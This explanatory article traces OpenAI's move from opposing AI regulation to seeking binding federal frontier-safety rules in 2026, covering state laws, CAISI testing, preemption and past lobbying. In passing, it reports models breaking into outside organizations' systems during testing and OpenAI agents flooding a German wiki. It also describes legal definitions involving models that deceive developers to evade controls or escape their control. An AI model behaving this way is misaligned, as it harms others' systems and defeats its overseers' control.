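# OpenAI's shift from opposing AI regulation to seeking binding federal safety rules in 2026

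## Who makes AI safety rules in the United States?

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked the US Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for the most capable AI systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Two days later, Euronews described the request as a reversal in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had lobbied for light, largely voluntary federal rules that would override state laws.

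The United States had no mandatory national rules on AI safety. Shah noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress had still passed none by early December. The country had company promises, a federal testing office that works by agreement, and a handful of state laws.

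### Voluntary commitments

Until 2026 the safety practices of American AI developers rested mostly on voluntary commitments, which a company can withdraw without breaking the law, rather than on binding rules, which carry legal penalties. The most important of these commitments were frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they look for in their models, what level of capability triggers extra precautions, and what those precautions are. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Lehane cites it as obliging the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, though OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

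In the findings that open their 2025 safety law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators accepted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks. But they also found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. Lehane conceded part of the point in his September post, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

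### CAISI, the federal testing office

The federal body closest to the subject is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It dates from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration kept it. CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with the companies. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic made theirs in 2024. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026, by which time the two earlier agreements had been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

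The government sees models before the public does. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by that month, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The article describes the evaluations as voluntary, although "subject to" in its headline misleadingly suggests a duty. The agreements did not let CAISI compel a company to hand over a model, and a company could legally decline to sign one.

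Funding also limits CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a House bill that would raise the office's funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget ceiling allows, but argues that money alone probably wouldn't give CAISI the authority it needs. OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to supply some of that authority in a June policy agenda, which called for a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. Read literally, that wording puts the duty on CAISI, so testing would remain voluntary for developers unless the law also required them to cooperate.

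### The three state laws

Several states have passed frontier AI safety laws, but Congress has not. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed his state's law, said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The three laws share a core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWT, and long stretches of the statutes match word for word.

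All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face the main civil penalties.

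The computing threshold is a rough proxy for what a model can do. In September, OpenAI asked for capability-based regulation, in which a developer's duties depend on the model's abilities. California's lawmakers evidently expected the threshold to become outdated, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions.

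| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
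| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These laws mainly require developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that used to be voluntary. Each company, rather than the state, decides in its framework how much risk it may run, and it can be penalized for departing from what it wrote. It may also amend the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with a vague framework therefore has less to fear from these laws than one with a precise framework, at least until someone outside the company checks.

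Other duties are about disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. Every three months by default, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

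"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

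The duty to report incidents is nearly as narrow. A "critical safety incident" involves death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model under test broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage but hurt nobody, the incident would probably fall outside this definition unless the model had also deceived its developer in that way. Shah mentions several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing.

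Governor Kathy Hochul made her signature on New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* conditional on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act still differs in having a quicker reporting deadline and a regulator with the power to write further rules. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has paid its share of the regulator's costs and filed a disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts.

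Illinois adopted the disclosure statement and added the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance and internal controls but does not require the auditor to test the model, so it could find a company fully compliant with a framework that was too weak.

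The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue at which a developer becomes liable for it. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Each law caps them regardless of how much harm results, but leaves other legal remedies in place. The laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement than through the fines.

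### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It follows from the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a matter. Courts can also infer preemption where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room. Congress can set either a floor, a minimum that states are free to exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further.

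Congress could override state laws such as SB 53 and replace them with stricter duties, weaker ones or none. A company's support for "a national standard" therefore reveals little without knowing what the standard contains and whether it lets states set stricter rules. OpenAI's June agenda endorsed preemption of state laws on the same frontier safety risks, provided that a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

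The president cannot override state AI laws by executive order. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). States may face lawsuits under the order, but their laws stand until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

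State lawmakers planned for federal action. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York let their regulators accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. Some states also preempt local rules. California bars its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

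In July, Lehane (2026) explained why OpenAI prefers one federal rule, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. OpenAI argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard to enforce, confuses consumers, and takes up developers' resources, especially at start-ups. It also argues that states lack the classified information and technical staff needed to judge national security risks.

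The argument about expertise is the stronger of the two. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes knowledge that a state emergency office is unlikely to have. The argument about start-ups applies poorly to these laws, because few small firms could afford to train a model above the threshold, and one that did would avoid the main penalties if its revenue stayed under $500 million. The laws are also fairly consistent so far. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states, though it has to file with several offices.

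A developer has more reason to worry that one state after another will add stricter rules. A federal law that bars states from exceeding its requirements ends that risk. It also gives a company just one law to influence, in Congress. Whether this helps the company depends on whether Congress is likely to be stricter than the most demanding state.

With Congress deadlocked, Lehane has promoted an alternative he calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes it as a backup plan, adopted as the industry's push for favorable federal legislation faltered.

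### The people at OpenAI

Lehane, whom Politico calls OpenAI's top lobbyist and political strategist, wrote the July and September statements and is the company's main voice on legislation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, tends to address broader issues. In mid-2026, for example, he proposed a US-led international forum to set accepted standards for AI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 to back candidates favourable to the AI industry. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. As OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon signed the company's 2024 letter opposing an earlier, tougher California bill.

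## What did OpenAI ask for in September 2026?

In his September 9 post, Lehane committed OpenAI to pressing Congress for mandatory national rules, backing state bills until Congress acted, working with rival laboratories on voluntary standards, and arguing for compatible standards in other countries.

The request to Congress matters most, but Lehane describes it only briefly. He refers readers to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page paper from June that he calls the Blueprint, for the design. Most of the federal proposal was therefore three months old. The main additions were a duty to monitor models for misalignment (pursuing an objective in ways that violate what developers or users intend) and a duty to warn organizations whose systems a model has broken into.

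### The federal proposal

Under the Blueprint, each developer would first test its own models for severe risks. OpenAI lists cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of more capable successors. The developer would have to install safeguards and explain why the remaining risk is under control. CAISI would then evaluate the most capable models before public release, assessing their capabilities, how well their safeguards work and how much risk remains.

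This evaluation would be mandatory for developers, which OpenAI's June policy agenda had left unclear. It would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI has not suggested a date.

CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the Blueprint's title, Khan (2026) calls the lack of a veto the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks. A developer could still release a model after a published warning, and a later lawsuit would not undo the harm. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

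Publication would still give CAISI some leverage. If a developer released a model against published advice, anyone who later sued it could use that advice as evidence. But if CAISI ran out of time, it would have no finding to publish, so the deadline rule would remove the only pressure on developers that the rest of the design relies on.

OpenAI also wants outside bodies to check developers regularly. Every year, a large developer would hire an independent auditor to judge whether it had followed its own safety framework and whether its internal controls worked, much as Illinois will require. Organizations certified by CAISI would also conduct periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds, and report to CAISI on their security, internal monitoring, strength of safeguards and powerful models in internal use. These assessments could catch risks that a test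 before public release would miss, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

Few organizations are qualified to do this work. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess them directly. This might be quicker, and companies would not be paying their own examiners. The idea is reasonable, but it would add to the workload of CAISI, whose limited capacity is already the main constraint on the testing plan.

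On cybersecurity, the Blueprint would have companies protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal insiders. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. In August, OpenAI had also asked California for protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lehane's September request for "stronger cybersecurity protections" could cover both.

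Incident reporting is less developed. The Blueprint would require companies to report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including dangerous model behavior and unauthorized access to sensitive weights, but it does not define such an incident or set a deadline. In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI was still working out which other serious incidents a federal rule should cover. Deciding this could take a long time. Khan notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

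There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with frontier developers, academics, national security agencies and international partners. Developers would share their own measurements, certified assessors would check them using CAISI's methods, and CAISI would advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace. No result would automatically trigger a restriction. Khan worries that companies would shape the benchmark by supplying the expertise and the data, even if CAISI formally wrote it.

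OpenAI's use of the term "recursive self-improvement" changed between June and September. In June the company said it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems", which it described as AI accelerating AI development. In September Lehane also described AI speeding up research, but wrote that this "is not recursive self-improvement". A law using the June definition might apply to current models, while one that covered only the fully autonomous process Lehane describes would not.

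National preparedness, also on Lehane's list, would mostly be the government's job. The Blueprint recommends tighter export controls on advanced chips, investment in biological and cyber defenses, and a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. Under the ban, a developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might still be unable to sell it to the government.

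### Monitoring and the duty to notify

Lehane writes that developers "should be required" to monitor for misaligned behavior and to demonstrate that they have effective safeguards. This is a call for a requirement rather than another voluntary commitment, although it appears in a passage about industry standards. He does not say who would judge whether the safeguards are effective. The assessors in the Blueprint could probably do it, since they would examine internal monitoring, among other things.

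He ties monitoring to disclosure, because a developer cannot report a breach it has not noticed. His proposed duty to notify follows several incidents in which models reached outside systems during tests. A company would have to send prompt written notice to the affected parties if all of these conditions held:

- The breach happened while the company was developing or evaluating the model.
- The model got around another organization's security controls.
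- It had no authorization to do so.
- It materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organization's protected systems or confidential information.

The duty would fill a gap in the Blueprint, which covers incidents involving deployed models. It would also apply to break-ins that cause no injury, most of which the state laws don't cover.

A failed attack would not meet the conditions, though, nor would misuse of a website that had no security controls to get around. The developer would be the first to judge whether the access was material. "Prompt" could mean hours or weeks, whereas New York and Illinois set a 72-hour limit for the incidents they cover. The notice would go to the victim, with no stated duty to inform a regulator or the public. Both rules might also fail to cover a model that OpenAI's staff were using for ordinary work, if the law treated it as neither under development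 nor deployed.

### What OpenAI says it already does

Lehane mixes these requests with descriptions of OpenAI's own safeguards, and some coverage confused the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among the requested rules. In the post, the evaluation is a check for misalignment that OpenAI says it introduced for its Astra model, which must pass it before wider use inside the company. Lehane does not ask Congress to require it.

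| Subject | What OpenAI wants the law to require | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitoring for misaligned behavior, with proof of effective safeguards | Wider monitoring in training and testing; for Astra, monitoring of complete records of the model's activity, including its written reasoning |
| Before wider internal use | No check at this stage; periodic outside assessments would cover internal use | A mandatory alignment evaluation, introduced for Astra |
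| Before public release | A CAISI evaluation, without power to block | Testing by CAISI under a voluntary agreement |
| Incidents | Notice to organizations that a model has breached; federal reporting of other serious incidents | A reporting framework for misalignment, still in development |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Stronger isolation of frontier research |
| Slowing or stopping | No specific legal trigger | A promise to slow or stop when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system |

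The last row is the most important because it goes well beyond disclosure. Lehane writes that governments should set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and that meeting them should take priority over making models more capable. But neither the post nor the Blueprint proposes giving a US agency the power to order a halt. For now, the commitment depends on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

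### Who the rules would cover

Lehane wants the federal rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. Duties would increase with a model's capabilities and risks, but he doesn't give a threshold for when they should begin, either in computing power, which the state laws use, or in scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

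The rules would also exclude most open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lehane argues that these models mainly compete on cost, control and speed of response, and warns against turning frontier safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name". An open model at the frontier, however, would presumably have to meet the same requirements as a closed one.

Lehane asks for capability-based rules, which suggests a fixed threshold for dangerous capability, but he also wants them limited to a handful of companies, which suggests a threshold that rises as models improve. Congress would have to choose between the two as other developers catch up. Lehane himself expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. A fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies, some of them small. With a rising threshold, a model that needed strict testing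 in 2026 could escape it two years later without having become any safer.

Some of the duties are also poorly suited to open models. Khan notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see how people use them, so it has little chance of detecting and reporting incidents.

### The four California bills

While Congress deliberated, Lehane wanted states to keep passing laws. He endorsed four California bills on September 9, after the legislature had passed them, so OpenAI's support could no longer affect their wording. Governor Newsom signed all four that month. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, though Lehane does not say which.

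SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a process by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show their expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They may take payment from a company they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result.

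The law does not require any developer to hire an auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary framework. A developer that undergoes an audit under the state's standards can cite it in a lawsuit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier proposal that would have given developers more protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the person suing could prove otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that proposal before OpenAI endorsed the bill.

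AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The state must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct the audits AB 1405 covers without registering. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also describes rules on independence, protection for auditors' employees who report wrongdoing, and removal from the registry for violations. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but lawmakers softened this rule, and the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

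Together, these two laws should make AI auditors more trustworthy, but neither they nor California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Lehane writes that OpenAI would rather have Congress require technical assessments, because federal authorities could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. He presents SB 813 as groundwork for that federal system.

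SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, imposes new duties on AI companies to protect children who use companion chatbots. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it launches or substantially changes such a chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to determine users' ages or apply many of the children's protections to everyone. By default, children get no push notifications and can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. They face independent audits, and public prosecutors and children who suffer harm can sue them.

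AB 1864 regulates companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order, and manufacturers of benchtop machines that make it. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need the physical material. The law requires these companies to follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and publicly attest that they do. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), it makes the framework's recommendations mandatory, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day. Later federal revisions, whether they weaken or improve the framework, do not affect the California rule unless the legislature adopts them.

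Of the four bills, only SB 1119 directly requires AI companies to change how they run their products. The others increase the supply of competent auditors or add a safeguard in another industry. They may well be useful, but OpenAI's support for them is weak evidence that it is willing to accept binding rules on frontier models. Its support for mandatory audits in Illinois, and for similar provisions under consideration in Massachusetts, is better evidence.

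### Industry and international standards

OpenAI also offered to start working with other frontier labs on common standards, "with or without government support". Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent subject and presents OpenAI's planned framework for reporting misalignment as a starting point. He names no partner, timetable or body to check compliance. The offer appears to be a stopgap, because he says industry standards should complement federal law and not replace it.

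His international proposal is broader still. He wants countries to take compatible approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk, keeping humans in control and deciding when development should slow or stop. The Blueprint suggests that the existing network of government AI safety institutes could develop shared methods and, over time, help governments assess whether developers were applying agreed safeguards. Any agreement to slow down would need this kind of verification, because a country is unlikely to hold its companies back if it cannot tell whether others are doing the same. OpenAI does not explain how verification would work or what would happen to a country that broke the agreement.

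### What Lehane left out

Lehane asked Congress to act before its adjournment, due in December according to Shah, but he did not name a bill. He wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". In July he had been more specific, calling a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step with many provisions worth supporting. The September wording left OpenAI free to support almost any bill, or to decide that none raised safety standards enough.

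The post also proposes no penalties. The Blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies break their obligations and opposes blanket protection from liability, but it doesn't specify penalty amounts or name an enforcement agency. Khan adds that Congress would have to decide what standard of care a company owes, who can sue it, and whether following the rules counts as a defense. Without these details, nobody can tell how binding the rules would be.

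Lehane does not mention preemption either, although OpenAI's June agenda had endorsed it. But he recommends the Blueprint as the path to a federal framework, and the Blueprint asks for preemption on the same terms as the agenda. He also supports state action only until Congress acts, so the omission does not seem to reflect a change of position.

### Is it the EU AI Act?

The Next Web argued that OpenAI was asking Washington for broadly what the European Union had already enacted in its AI Act: capability tiers, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. This fairly describes one part of the Act, its rules for general-purpose models. Under those rules, providers of the most capable models have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains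 how to comply.

OpenAI has treated the European and American requirements as similar. In a letter on California policy, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the code already created requirements like many of those the state was considering. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single document explaining how its safety practices line up with both the code and California's SB 53. But Khan notes that the code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them in a federal law would take substantial work.

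The rest of the Act has little in common with OpenAI's request. Much of it regulates AI by use. It bans certain practices and sets special requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. These rules can apply to a small company with a simple model. OpenAI wants rules for a few laboratories and a short list of extreme risks. As Khan points out, the request leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses.

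Even for frontier models, the Blueprint differs from the Act. It would have a government office test the most capable models before release, while the Act leaves routine evaluation to the provider. But the Act allows the European Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, a power OpenAI does not want CAISI to have. OpenAI's proposal is therefore closer to the Act's frontier provisions than to the Act as a whole, but weaker than those provisions when a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

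Neither approach handles unfamiliar incidents well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages fits neither category neatly. Lehane's proposed duty to notify would cover such a case only if the agents had got around the site's security controls and the intrusion was material.

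## What did OpenAI lobby for from 2023 to 2025?

OpenAI was initially open to regulation. In May 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license the most powerful AI models, which in one respect went further than anything the company asked for in 2026. Eight days later he complained about the law Europe was drafting. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, and in 2025 it asked the Trump administration for protection from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

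### Licenses for powerful models

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He said government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He also wanted the most powerful models to meet safety requirements, and raised the possibility of international coordination.

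Altman proposed a US or global agency that would issue licenses and could take them away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He thought oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train advanced models, including OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, GeekWire (2023) reported.

Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Altman's proposal, by contrast, would have given developers duties before anyone used their models. OpenAI's 2026 request for capability-based regulation of a handful of laboratories follows the same logic as Altman's proposal, so that part of its position dates back to at least 2023.

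A licensing agency could also have kept a model off the market, a power that OpenAI's 2026 proposal denies to CAISI. In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing, but at the same hearing he advocated the agency outright. Even so, he offered no draft law and Congress had passed nothing on the subject, so his proposal committed OpenAI to very little.

### The EU AI Act

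On May 24, in London, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's draft AI Act but could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not, Perrigo (2023) reported. He objected mainly to the "high risk" category, which, as then drafted, might have subjected ChatGPT and GPT-4 to additional safety requirements. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered.

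Altman was blunter with Reuters, telling it that the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it would be pulled back. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after his first remarks, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act for almost a year. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system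 in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

The white paper asked for several specific changes:

- Officials should drop an amendment that would have classed AI systems as high risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labeling rules were enough.
- Providers should be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without first going through a long official assessment.
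- Some minor uses in employment and education should fall outside the high-risk category, such as drafting a job description, or exam questions for a person to check.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave providers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, fewer duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported this separate category.

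Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." It is unclear how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft and Google, both much larger, had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. OpenAI said it had written the white paper at policymakers' request and that the draft had changed substantially since.

OpenAI was more comfortable with strict rules for future models than with moderate ones for its current products. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, found this stance confusing. He said the company asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safeguards, but refused when anyone proposed making those safeguards the legal minimum. OpenAI's defenders could answer a charge of hypocrisy by saying that Altman wanted strict rules only above a capability threshold, whereas the European draft might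 have covered every general-purpose system, however weak. That defense works well enough for GPT-3 but less well for GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, because a licensing threshold high enough to exclude GPT-4 would have covered almost nothing then on sale.

### The letter against SB 1047

The next concrete proposal was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to evaluate them for foreseeable dangers before release and to be able to shut them down. It would also have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms their models caused.

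OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 on August 21, 2024, in a letter signed by Jason Kwon (*Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safe development, but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. His main argument was that national security required federal expertise to judge chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that states competing with federal agencies for scarce specialists would leave everyone with fewer.

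Kwon also argued that one clear federal framework would help the United States compete with China, while a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He warned that SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. He said states could still pass narrower laws on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and could help build data centers and power plants.

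Wiener replied the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, he noted that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". He took this as a sign that the company considered the core requirements reasonable, but its silence is weak evidence of that. His other answers were stronger. He agreed that Congress would ideally regulate AI but doubted that it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He also said that a company would gain nothing by leaving California, because the bill would still apply to it.

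OpenAI's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's call for a national agency in his testimony, but it no longer included licensing. To show that OpenAI supported federal action, Kwon named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. He said one would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), another would widen access to research resources, and the third would strengthen AI education. None of these aims involves a safety duty for developers. He also cited the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other laboratories had made to the White House, and President Biden's executive order on AI. The practical alternative to SB 1047 was therefore a system that relied mostly on companies' promises.

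Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He then appointed a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models, and their report became the basis for SB 53.

### The March 2025 offer to the White House

President Trump ended the federal safety policy that Kwon had praised. After taking office in January 2025, he rescinded Biden's executive order and asked his science office to write an AI Action Plan by July, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The office invited suggestions from the public, and OpenAI sent its own on March 13.

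In that submission, Lehane (2025) proposed a trade in which companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would give officials information about their models' risks and about capabilities useful for national security, as well as access to the models where appropriate. The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, and could offer testing on secure federal premises.

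In return, companies that took part would receive:

- liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, for which Lehane gave SB 1047 as the example
- classified intelligence about threats, with tools for dealing with them
- strong protection for any information they shared
- easier routes to government contracts, including national security projects
- a single point of contact for the whole federal government

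This trade would have freed participating companies from state rules without binding them to any federal rule. Lehane did not propose a safety standard that a company would have to meet to keep its protection, or say what would happen if federal testers found a serious problem and the company released the model anyway. Because only participants would get this relief, companies had a strong reason to join, but not necessarily to act on the test results.

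The government would have benefited, because regular testing by people with security clearances could find dangers that a state office would miss. States would have lost little at the time, because SB 1047 had failed and OpenAI was asking for protection mainly against frontier safety laws that no state had passed yet. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

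He justified the request partly by citing the number of state bills, "781 and counting" in 2025. That figure overstates the burden because it counted proposals, most of which never become law, and included every kind of AI bill, while the preemption he specified concerned frontier model security. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a sympathetic commentary, described preemption as a way to eliminate all the pending bills at once, but OpenAI's more detailed wording was narrower.

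OpenAI's other main argument was about competition with China. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that Lehane described as at best on a par with several American ones. He took it as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. He wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so strict laws would burden American companies and benefit their Chinese competitors. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the submission, OpenAI suggested that China would take the lead if the administration did not adopt the company's ideas.

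This argument has some truth, but it applies to any costly regulation, so it doesn't support moving regulation to Washington. A strict federal law, too, would be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against DeepSeek. In 2024, Kwon had cited competition with China as a reason for clear federal rules, but Lehane was now using it to support a voluntary federal program.

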